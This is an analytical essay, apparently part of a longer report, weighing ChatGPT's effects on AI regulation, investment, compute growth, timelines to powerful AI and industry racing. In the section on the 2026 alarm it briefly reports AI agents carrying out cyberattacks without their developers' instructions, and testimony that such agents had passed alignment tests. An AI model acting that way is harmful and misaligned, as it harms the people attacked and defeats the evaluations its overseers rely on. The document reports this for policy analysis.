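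The boom also nearly eliminated the rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed to replace binding obligations with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers. One of them, the French company Mistral, was seven months old and owed much of its early funding to excitement about chatbots.

American federal policy came sooner but didn't last. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Individual states have gone further. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one a year later. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed with its RAISE Act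 in December 2025.

There is only weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the state laws, because so much else had happened in AI by the time they passed. ChatGPT helped create the industry these laws regulate and voters' demand for regulation, but so did every important model that followed.

### Advocates who wanted more

None of these rules requires a company to show that a model is safe before training it. For some governance advocates, this is enough to conclude that ChatGPT harmed AI safety, because its release set off an industry boom and the rules that followed mostly added paperwork. Helen Toner, a governance researcher then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote an October 2023 paper that linked the launch to frantic corner-cutting at other companies.

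Although the public had become more worried about AI, the boom had also given opponents of strict rules far more money to fight them. Richer and more numerous AI companies can hire more lobbyists, and a government whose economy depends on AI investment will hesitate to slow it down. In 2025 investors and executives, including Greg Brockman, put over $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI.

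Mowshowitz made a related argument in 2023, that without OpenAI there would have been no Anthropic, DeepMind would have worked quietly and more slowly, and Microsoft would not have been deploying chatbots. He thought the race OpenAI had started was by far the decisive consideration. But he added that if everyone could agree not to train and release the next generation of models, he would be "pretty happy" that OpenAI had released GPT-4.

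That test is useful because it makes the alarm's value depend on what people do in response. They didn't agree, and companies have trained several more generations of models since. MIRI similarly credits ChatGPT with starting the conversation but wants that conversation to lead to an international halt. By this standard, the institutes and transparency laws are evidence that governments noticed the problem but did much less than it required.

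Defenders of the alarm can answer that regulation nearly always starts small. An incident report can't stop a dangerous model today, but a government that has never received one is unlikely to know which models to stop. This is true, but whether starting small is enough depends on how much time is left. Judging by his own numbers, Critch appears to have expected the world to fall short. He called an adequate international effort unlikely but worth pursuing.

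Bengio has also lost some patience with the companies. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded staff to leave. His advice, which was not a judgement on the release of ChatGPT, goes against the view, popular in AI safety for years, that working for the leading companies is the best way to make them careful. If these staff leave, the people who remain may be less careful, and outsiders may hear less about what goes on inside. But one researcher had just shown how much attention a resignation can attract.

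### The alarm of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling" with human lives. His resignation followed reports of AI agents carrying out cyberattacks without instructions from their developers. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) described the largest laboratories as reeling from a cascade of events. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the resignation had drawn attention to AI safety.

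Politicians reacted within days. The Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was working on an AI safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relayed a report from the news site Semafor in which people with knowledge of the negotiations said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill. The sources are anonymous, but their account is more direct than most of the evidence about ChatGPT's effect, which is largely timing consistent with such an effect.

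On 10 September, Gold (2026) expected senators to introduce the bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). That Saturday, within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

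Obstacles appeared just as quickly. President Trump was enthusiastic about AI and had no interest in dystopian risks. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) thought a federal consensus "almost unimaginable this year". By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. The Sanders and Casar bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

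Congress moved slowly after the first alarm. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley led the subcommittee that heard Bengio in July 2023. More than three years later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the same two senators were pressing their leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

Some people distrusted the whole episode. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why politicians were panicking when they could use existing laws. They suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because the companies were spending money so fast, not because of safety. It is reasonable to suspect a company's motives when it asks for a rule that binds its competitors, but this theory doesn't explain why Coxon resigned.

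The executive branch has acted, at least on paper, by setting up a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. A body with that name would have been hard to imagine in 2022. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter in which a Democratic and a Republican senator ask the task force's chair for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats.

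In October New York's city council also considered a package of AI bills, at its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reported Coxon's testimony that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the present path. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who testified under subpoena, told the council that companies were already poor at noticing misaligned systems and would get much worse. He pointed out that the agents in one incident had scored reasonably well on alignment tests. The companies could not tell the council how big the risk was.

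Voters favoured caution but not a halt. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who held that view at 64%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm one another. It also found that 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

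These surveys asked different questions from Pew's, so their results can't be used to extend its series. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that worry had started to rise again after its flat years. It also found a wide party gap: 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If that gap becomes entrenched, more public concern may not lead to more legislation.

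### Did the alarm need a consumer product?

An employee's resignation and misbehaving agents caused the alarm of 2026, rather than a new chatbot. The agents' behavior worried even the people who had built them. A reader commenting on *AI 27 Portents of Gemini*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, had predicted many "fire alarms" for AI, especially through safety incidents.

This supports the people who refuse to credit ChatGPT. If alarming incidents happen anyway once AI is capable enough, the public would have become alarmed at about the same stage of AI development without the release.

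In 2023, a commenter on Critch's post asked whether there could ever be public concern without the hype and funding. The 2026 episode also bears on that question. Its trigger was a warning rather than a product launch, so it gave investors nothing new to be excited about. But investment no longer depended on surprise by then, and the warning didn't deter investors either, since Anthropic made its stock market debut two months later.

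But the audience in 2026 had been using chatbots for nearly four years. Before ChatGPT, several senior researchers left OpenAI over its approach to safety and founded Anthropic, and few people outside the field noticed. Jan Leike's resignation in 2024 got much more attention because OpenAI was famous by then, but it didn't lead to a comparable rush to legislate. By the time of Coxon's warning, people knew the companies and had also seen their systems do something frightening. That response may have required a famous product, but clearly required more than that.

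An alarm from incidents would also come late. Amodei thinks that agents like those of 2026 could be far more dangerous within a year. If the incidents had been the first thing to worry the public, governments would have begun that year with no institutes to test models and few officials who understood the subject, and Europe's obligations for the most capable models might have been much weaker. The early alarm gave governments roughly three years to prepare for the later one. They used part of that time well, but American legislators spent most of it without passing a federal law.

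The launch on 30 November gave politicians at most a few months more than they would have had if OpenAI had waited for GPT-4 in March. The political gain is much larger if nobody would otherwise have released a capable chatbot for years, but so is the launch's contribution to the AI boom.

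## How much sooner did ChatGPT make powerful AI arrive?

Estimates of how much ChatGPT's release sped up the arrival of powerful AI range from about a week to seven years. Nobody can observe when powerful AI would have arrived without ChatGPT, so every estimate depends on guesses about how money, computing power and ideas turn into progress. Some of the people who made these estimates also wrote down their reasoning.

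### The ten-billion-dollar argument

The most detailed attempt to answer this question is an exchange between Oliver Habryka and Paul Christiano that began in January 2023, in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT brought an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He based this on the arms race it had set off between Google and Microsoft and on the rise in OpenAI's valuation.

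Christiano thought one could reasonably call the release destructive, but not attribute $10 billion of investment to it. He believed people would have realized what language models could do sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.

He also doubted Habryka's way of assigning causes. One could make an equally good case for the founding of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to invest in it, Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively, or the surprising effectiveness of the transformer, the neural network design behind these models. If each deserved credit on the same scale, the total would far exceed all the variation in AI investment there was to explain.

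Habryka replied by estimating total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought this total varied by about 50% between good and bad years, and that roughly half of the variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of that to have added $10 billion. He found that share modest for by far the biggest AI product in years, and said even 40% would not have seemed crazy to him.

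Much of the disagreement then disappeared, because Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting. An extra $10 billion on a total of $200–500 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. He guessed that such an increase could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for the release's other effects, he estimated overall that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

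Christiano didn't show how he got from percentages to weeks, though he listed some factors, such as how fast investment was growing anyway and how quickly its returns diminish. A rough calculation, which is not his, makes his estimate easier to judge. If AI spending grows by 30% a year, a permanent 2% increase means reaching each level of spending about four weeks early, and a 5% increase means about ten weeks. For Christiano's estimates of one and two weeks to be right, money has to account for between a fifth and a quarter of progress, with the rest coming from things that are harder to buy quickly, like new ideas and experienced researchers. That is a defensible view, but someone who thinks money matters twice as much would double his estimates.

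Habryka thought this particular money mattered more because of where it would go. He guessed that it would shorten timelines three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, since a good part of it would go directly to the pursuit of AGI. (He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on all-out AGI research. He was hugely uncertain about all of these multipliers.)

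Neither of them calculated how the multiplier changes the percentage. At three times the usual effect, $10 billion has the effect of $30 billion, which is 6% of $500 billion. At five times, it has the effect of $50 billion, which is 25% of $200 billion. The 2–5% therefore becomes 6–25%. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by the same factors gives three to ten weeks.

Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, which he said wasn't enormously far from Christiano's estimate, though still a good bit higher. He went higher partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and partly because he expected new investment to attract more. He also worried that more companies were now pursuing AGI, and that Google and Microsoft seemed to him much less careful than the existing laboratories. An estimate in weeks doesn't capture these concerns well.

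After UBS published its estimate of 100 million monthly users, Habryka raised his figure for ChatGPT's impact by half, to $15 billion. That is 3–7.5% of his total, or 9–37.5% with the multiplier. At the top of that last range, ChatGPT would have affected timelines as much as more than a third of the world's AI spending did. That figure combines the lowest total with the highest multiplier, and at least one of them is probably wrong.

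Another participant thought Habryka's total was too high. If four large technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI in 2023, then at plausible salaries and equipment costs each would need about 55,000 people working on it, and these companies employed only 100,000–200,000 people each. This participant guessed that the major companies would spend closer to $50 billion between them. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups brings the total to $150 billion, of which ChatGPT's $10 billion is nearly 7%. The lower total therefore makes the release look more important.

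Christiano later withdrew part of his objection that the separate effects would add up to too much. The variances of independent causes add, so 100 such causes that each move investment by $10 billion up or down produce a standard deviation of $100 billion rather than $1,000 billion. Causes can also depend on each other. A commenter gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each founder's contribution is then the whole company, so the two contributions add up to twice the company. Similarly, ChatGPT could have raised investment by $10 billion even if the same $10 billion also required Microsoft's decision to back OpenAI.

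### Three to seven years

In May 2023, the commenter on Andrew Critch's post who refused to thank OpenAI for sounding the alarm also estimated that somebody would have developed something like ChatGPT three to seven years later if OpenAI had not bet on scaling GPT-2 up into GPT-3 and had not invested in RLHF. The commenter argued that few organisations were in a position to try either, and that even fewer would have tried in the near term. The commenter called this estimate eyeballing and asked for better-informed ones.

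| Who made the estimate | What they remove from history | Delay to powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Commenter on Critch's post | OpenAI's bets on scaling and RLHF | 3–7 years |

The commenter's estimated delay is about 40 to 360 times as long as Christiano's, but they were answering different questions. Christiano imagines a world without the launch but with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the commenter imagines a world without those models or anything other laboratories learned from seeing them work. A person could accept both figures and conclude that the launch was a tiny part of OpenAI's effect on timelines. Critics of the launch therefore can't use the larger figure against it.

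The larger number also depends on a questionable assumption, that nobody else would have made these bets for years. Google was certainly able to build such models, since its PaLM was probably the most powerful language model in the world at one point. But Google built PaLM after OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 that scaling worked, so PaLM doesn't show what Google would have done without that example.

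The commenter also assumes that delaying ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by about as much. The commenter reasons that language models are impressive and useful enough to drive AGI development, so they arrive a fairly predictable time before it. But chips would have kept getting cheaper during the delay, which would have let a late starter scale up much faster than OpenAI did and recover some of the lost time. Christiano expects attempts to slow scaling in general to be partly offset in the same way, since spending would start from a lower level and then grow faster.

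The commenter described two simplified worlds to explain why this matters. In the first, AGI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough, whatever anyone discovers. OpenAI's early models then provide useful warnings and something to study without bringing AGI closer. In the second, the price of computing power is irrelevant, and AGI arrives once people have taken a certain series of steps, such as inventing the transformer or trying out an expensive old idea. OpenAI then brings the date forward each time it takes a step that others would have taken later. The commenter thought neither world was real but that ours was closer to the second.

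This reasoning works well for OpenAI's research but less well for the release of ChatGPT. The release gave researchers few new ideas, so it might have done little direct harm in the world where progress depends on ideas. For the world where progress depends on computing power, the commenter assumes the price of computing power falls by itself. But developers can also get more computing power by spending more, and companies spent more because of ChatGPT. The release could therefore have sped up progress most in the same simplified world where OpenAI is not to blame for GPT-3.

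### Fundamentals and accidents

Christiano noticed a persistent difference between himself and Habryka. He tends to think that "fundamentals matter more", while Habryka tends to see events as contingent and random. Christiano said he finds Habryka's explanations implausible for other technologies as well as AI.

He seems to use "fundamentals" to mean conditions that hold no matter who acts on them. By late 2022, language models were good enough to be useful, and more computing power was making them better. If those conditions caused the boom, any of several events could have started it, and a world without ChatGPT would soon have resembled the actual one. Someone who thinks accidents matter more would expect small differences to grow. Perhaps a different product would have alarmed Google less, or come out in a worse year for raising money, and some of today's competitors would never have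 entered the field.

Believers in fundamentals can use GPT-4's release date to limit how much sooner ChatGPT made powerful AI arrive. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. Suppose that without ChatGPT the boom had begun with GPT-4 and then run exactly as it did. Everything that depended on the boom would have happened fifteen weeks later. Powerful AI also depends on things that would have happened on time, so it would have arrived less than fifteen weeks later. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is well within this limit, but the top of Habryka's range reaches or slightly exceeds it. To defend the top of that range, one has to say that without ChatGPT the boom would also have been smaller, or that the public might have taken less notice of GPT-4.

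### What happened to the money

Habryka's figure of $10 billion now looks low. Stanford's AI Index reported that private investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose by about $22 billion in 2023 to $25.2 billion, a nearly eightfold increase. Private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, so investors were moving money towards the companies Habryka was most worried about. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had reached a valuation of $29 billion by January 2023.

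ChatGPT wasn't responsible for all of that $22 billion. Image generators had already excited investors in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft was in talks to put more money into OpenAI that October, before ChatGPT was released. But if ChatGPT caused even half of one year's increase, its effect would exceed Habryka's original figure, and the increases continued after that year.

Spending by the largest technology companies is much bigger and harder to interpret. It was growing quickly long before ChatGPT. According to Voronoi, the combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived things such as buildings and computers) of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta rose from $23.8 billion in 2015 to $94.2 billion in 2020. That is growth of about 32% a year. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* puts the big cloud companies' total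 at $158 billion in 2022 and $411 billion in 2025, which is growth of about 38% a year. The two sets of figures cover different groups of companies, so the six-point difference in growth rates means little.

Growth was slower than the average at first. Company filings show that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $31.5 billion in 2022 and only $32.3 billion in 2023, while Amazon and Meta cut their capital spending that year. (Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon had been building too many warehouses.) Growth then sped up. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, found that five companies, the same four plus Oracle, had increased their spending by 70% a year since GPT-4's release, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated this trend to $770 billion for 2026, and first-quarter spending was $156.1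 billion against a projected $155.1 billion, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch, when "AI fever took hold". He describes the timing reasonably well, but a change in trend after the launch wouldn't prove that the launch caused it, and it is hard even to say how large the change was.

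If the cloud companies' spending had kept growing at 32% a year from its 2022 level without ChatGPT, it would have reached about $360 billion in 2025, which would mean the boom added around $50 billion that year. If growth had instead slowed to 15%, as it might well have when companies were cutting back after the pandemic, spending would have reached only about $240 billion, and the boom would have added $170 billion. Both baselines are plausible, but the second makes the estimated effect more than three times as large. Epoch AI avoids this problem by fitting its growth curve only to data from after the second quarter of 2023. The curve describes the boom well, but it can't be used to measure what the launch changed because it starts after the launch.

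Even with a perfect baseline, we would have to separate ChatGPT's effect from those of GPT-4 and other developments around the same time. In March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Nvidia had already announced the H100, the chip that most companies bought early in the boom. Later spending also depended on later models, since a company planning a data centre in 2025 was looking at what AI could do then and probably not thinking much about GPT-3.5.

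### Computing power and capability

Computing power is a more direct measure than dollars of what developers use. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It describes the faster 2023 growth as a surge that followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, led by Nvidia's H100 chip.

We can convert that surge into time, though this calculation isn't Epoch's. If additions had grown by 2.5 times in 2023 as well, they would have ended the year at less than half their actual level, and at the same growth rate they would have needed about eleven more months to reach it. So the surge put the supply of new AI chips most of a year ahead of where steady growth would have taken it. Steady growth at this rate is a fairly natural assumption, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance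 of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, which is also about 2.5 times a year.

That is a much bigger shift than anything Christiano or Habryka had in mind, but ChatGPT can't have caused all of it. Some of the surge came from replacing older chips with H100s, which are considerably faster and would have sold anyway. GPT-4 would have caused some of the rest. Having chips a year early also doesn't mean having powerful AI a year early, since companies use many of the chips to serve customers and progress depends on other things too.

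The computing power used to train the largest language models shows no such surge. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times, and the same trend holds before and after November 2022. This looks like strong evidence for Christiano's fundamentals. If developers were going to train models of a certain size in 2025 regardless of ChatGPT, its release hardly mattered.

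But an exponential trend in computing power becomes more expensive to continue every year. Chips improve by less than five times a year, so developers also have to spend much more on each generation of models. In 2020 a laboratory could do that with one generous backer. By 2025 it needed revenue, or investors who expected a great deal of it, and many of those investors had first become interested because of chatbots. Without ChatGPT or something like it, growth in computing power might have slowed. We therefore can't tell from the steady trend whether the release had no effect or kept the trend going.

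People in AI safety care most about what the models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. That speed-up came some sixteen months after ChatGPT was released. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Progress on that measure also sped up, by 40% in October 2024, according to Epoch AI.

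Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to the reinforcement learning used to train them. By Epoch's count, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first of these models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the faster trend on the index began about five months before the first reasoning model came out.

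The index is poorly suited to detecting a change in November 2022. It begins in December 2021, less than a year before ChatGPT's release, and Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a separate test, Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, but only relative to a trend that begins in 2023. The index's scale also depends partly on modelling choices, so a 10-point gain at one level may not represent the same amount of progress as a 10-point gain at another. If several measures share the same benchmark flaws, their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration.

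Subject to those warnings, the index can be used for one more rough calculation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* recorded a score of about 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra two years later, so the faster pace has continued. If the boom ChatGPT set off caused a tenth of the acceleration, perhaps by paying for the computing power that reasoning models need, then without it the index would have risen by 14.3 points a year since April 2024 instead of 15. AI would now be about six weeks behind where it is. If the boom caused half of the acceleration, AI would be about nine months behind. If it caused all of it, AI would be more than two years behind, but that is hard to believe because researchers also had to discover how to train these models.

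These numbers don't favour any single estimate, but they make some estimates more reasonable than others for a given counterfactual. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, the boom would have started at most a few months later, and a delay of a few weeks to powerful AI seems about right. Christiano's figure answered roughly that question, because he expected GPT-4 to draw people's attention to AI anyway. If nobody had offered the public a capable chatbot for several years, his figure is probably much too low. Some of the growth in chip supply would have come later, training runs would have been harder to fund, and it is easy to imagine a delay of many months, perhaps more than a year. Data from after 2022 can't test the claim that OpenAI's earlier bets brought powerful AI three to seven years closer, since those bets had already succeeded by then.

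### Forecasts moved further than arrival dates

Many people remember ChatGPT as the moment when AGI suddenly got closer. Often what they remember is a change in their own expectations.

The best figures come from AI Impacts, a project that surveys machine learning researchers. It asked them when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their overall forecast barely changed over six years of progress, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the summer of 2022. In the autumn of 2023, little more than a year later, it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

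The 13-year shift in forecasts could in principle entirely reflect better information, with no change in when AGI arrives, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 13 years. Someone who learns that a train is nearer than she thought should expect it sooner, even though the train hasn't sped up. Researchers in 2022 had underestimated existing language models, and they learned this from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Christiano described the same gap between perception and reality among investors.

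The people who had followed language models most closely should then have changed their minds least, and some evidence suggests they did. Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential forecast of when AI would transform the world, moved her central estimate from about 2050 to about 2040 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. She attributed most of the change to thinking and talking more about the subject rather than to events in the world. Soon after the release, one member of the Effective Altruism Forum said that ChatGPT hadn't changed their estimate much, because they had seen other language models, but that it made the prospect of powerful AI arriving soon feel a lot more real.

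Small changes in wording can also shift forecasts like these by decades. In the same 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *occupation* by 2116, nearly 70 years later than their date for every *task*. The 13-year change between surveys therefore deserves some caution.

The heads of AI companies have changed their forecasts since ChatGPT's release, but not always because of it. In autumn 2024, Demis Hassabis said AGI might come in as soon as ten years, but in January 2025 he said it was probably three to five years away. Reasoning models had appeared in between. Company heads also have a commercial interest in sounding confident, so their forecasts are weaker evidence about arrival dates than they might seem.

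A change in forecasts can still affect when AGI arrives. An investor who decides that AGI is ten years away instead of thirty may fund a data centre she would otherwise have refused, and that data centre speeds up AI development. But the spending figures already include its cost, so adding the change in her forecast as a separate effect of ChatGPT would count the data centre's effect twice.

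## Would the companies have raced without ChatGPT?

How much ChatGPT sped up the arrival of powerful AI depends largely on what other companies would have done without it. Somebody else would almost certainly have released a similar product, probably within months. Rivals might have responded to that product with the same haste, and most of the harm that critics describe depends on whether they would have.

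### A popular chatbot was coming

By the autumn of 2022, several companies had chatbots that they were keeping private or showing to only a few people. Google had LaMDA, DeepMind had Sparrow and Anthropic had an early version of Claude. At OpenAI, some employees were building a "super-assistant" while co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface, according to a Reuters investigation that Inside Retail republished in June 2026. With this many projects under way, one company's restraint could only delay a public launch until another company decided to go ahead.

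The public could talk to weaker chatbots before ChatGPT. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to Americans in August 2022, and Character.AI, a start-up whose founders had worked on LaMDA at Google, opened its chatbot to everyone that September. People who think the race was inevitable can cite these products to show that ChatGPT was one of several public chatbots. But neither caused an emergency at Google, so a public chatbot evidently had to be more useful than these to start a race.

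Google had mixed incentives to release a chatbot. It earns most of its money from advertisements, many of them beside search results, and people have less reason to look at those if a chatbot answers their question. A release could also have damaged its reputation. In mid-November 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, three days after putting it online because critics showed that it made things up. A start-up has much less revenue and reputation to lose, so it seems more likely that a newcomer would have released a chatbot first than that Google would have.

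The journalist Karen Hao makes the best case that the race wasn't inevitable in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. After OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. By her account, Google's leaders didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources and had to scrape together their own. Chinese companies treated large language models as just another research topic. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, only OpenAI invested in scaling without reservation until ChatGPT showed it would pay.

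This is good evidence that the industry was waiting for proof of demand, but weaker evidence that the proof had to be ChatGPT, because GPT-4 in a chat window would have supplied it too. Google was also already developing large models, and in April 2022 it had announced PaLM, which was three times the size of GPT-3. Hao's argument works better against OpenAI's earlier bet on scaling than against the launch, because nobody else seemed about to make such a large bet.

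### How soon?

If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022, the next company to release a similar chatbot would probably have been OpenAI itself. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Sam Altman, who told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could. One of the four recalled that staff suddenly had two weeks to ship it.

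These dates agree with Greg Brockman's, but he remembered a trial run of the servers before GPT-4, while Reuters's sources remembered a response to a rival. Both could be true. But a company that only wants to test its servers has little reason to do it in two weeks, and the rush may help explain why some of OpenAI's safety staff didn't notice the launch, in the account Willison quoted. Reuters's sources are anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years earlier. March was also only being considered, so it is a likely date for the launch that didn't happen, not a certain one.

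Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2025 that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", NDTV reported. He said the chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out, and that people would not have been okay with Google releasing it in that state. In 2023, a reader of Andrew Critch's post guessed that Google was perhaps six months from releasing something similar to ChatGPT, but the reader gave no source, so the guess shouldn't carry much weight.

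Pichai was in a position to know, though he has a reason to make Google sound only slightly late. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. If he is right about the few months, ChatGPT barely changed when Google released a chatbot. If we guess that he meant six months, Bard came a little over two months early.

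Nobody with direct knowledge has said that, without ChatGPT, the public would have waited long for a capable chatbot. A three-year delay would have required OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all to hold back, and OpenAI was planning to release one.

### The answers from Google and Microsoft

Even if ChatGPT didn't change Google's release date, it might have changed what Google was willing to release then. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". According to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*, Pichai disrupted the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT, and the company reassigned teams to develop and release AI prototypes and products. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back to help. By January 2023, an internal slide presentation listed more than 20 products for the year and a version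 of the search engine with chatbot features.

Google's haste showed when Bard made a factual mistake about a space telescope in the company's promotional material, and Google's parent lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Pichai now says that releasing the chatbot in late 2022 would have been very risky, but Google announced it about ten weeks later. Either its engineers fixed a great deal over the winter or the company had become more willing to take the risk, and the bungled announcement suggests the second.

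Microsoft unveiled its new Bing the day after Google announced Bard. KubeDojo's *The Product Shock* describes how this turned a contest over chatbots into one over how people find information. The timing makes it doubtful that the new Bing was a reaction to ChatGPT, though critics usually list it as one. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and had seen the model behind the new Bing, an early GPT-4, in the summer of 2022. It would probably have put that model into its search engine in 2023 even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT first.

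That matters for Google too. A rival search engine running on GPT-4 threatens Google's business more directly than a research preview with no links, so without ChatGPT the code red might only have been delayed until February. But Bing's chatbot behaved very badly, and if it had been the first capable chatbot the public used, Google's managers might have seen it, like Galactica, as a reason to wait. By February they could no longer draw that conclusion, because ChatGPT had shown that tens of millions of people would forgive a chatbot's mistakes.

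Three years later the companies' positions were reversed. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had sent OpenAI's staff his own "code red" memo because Google's Gemini was gaining ground, and had promised a new reasoning model the following week. Fortune argued that OpenAI could not slow down because it needed to raise another $100 billion and keep its subscription revenue growing. The reversal supports the view that any strong product would have provoked the same reaction. But OpenAI in 2025 was defending about $10 billion in annual revenue from ChatGPT, a business that did not exist in 2022 and exists only because ChatGPT succeeded.

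### "Frantic corner-cutting"

*Decoding Intentions*, which Helen Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, linked ChatGPT's launch to corner-cutting elsewhere. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published the paper in October 2023. It is mainly about how governments and companies can make their intentions believable by sending costly signals, which are statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it breaks its word. It discusses ChatGPT in a case study of language models.

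OpenAI published a long and candid account of GPT-4's risks, known as a system card. The paper argues that this did little to convince people of the company's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT's blockbuster launch four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI presumably saw no need to test ChatGPT's safety in such detail, since its customers were already using GPT-3.5 widely. But the launch created a sense of urgency inside the big technology companies. Competitors tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews, and Google set up a fast-track "green lane" to release products sooner.

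The green lane is the best single piece of evidence that the release changed how carefully another company behaved. But the paper relied on press reports about Google's plans, and a quicker review isn't necessarily worse if the old one was slow for bureaucratic reasons. Nobody outside Google has shown which checks it dropped or what harm followed. Toner and her colleagues wrote that the release "appeared to spur" corner-cutting, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

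*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the mechanism. Human participants competed in a simplified AI race, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe development. Google was in a similar position in December 2022, when it had long thought of itself as the leader and discovered that the public disagreed. But the participants had no legal department or brand to protect, so the result is better evidence of the temptation than of how far a large company will give in to it.

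### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

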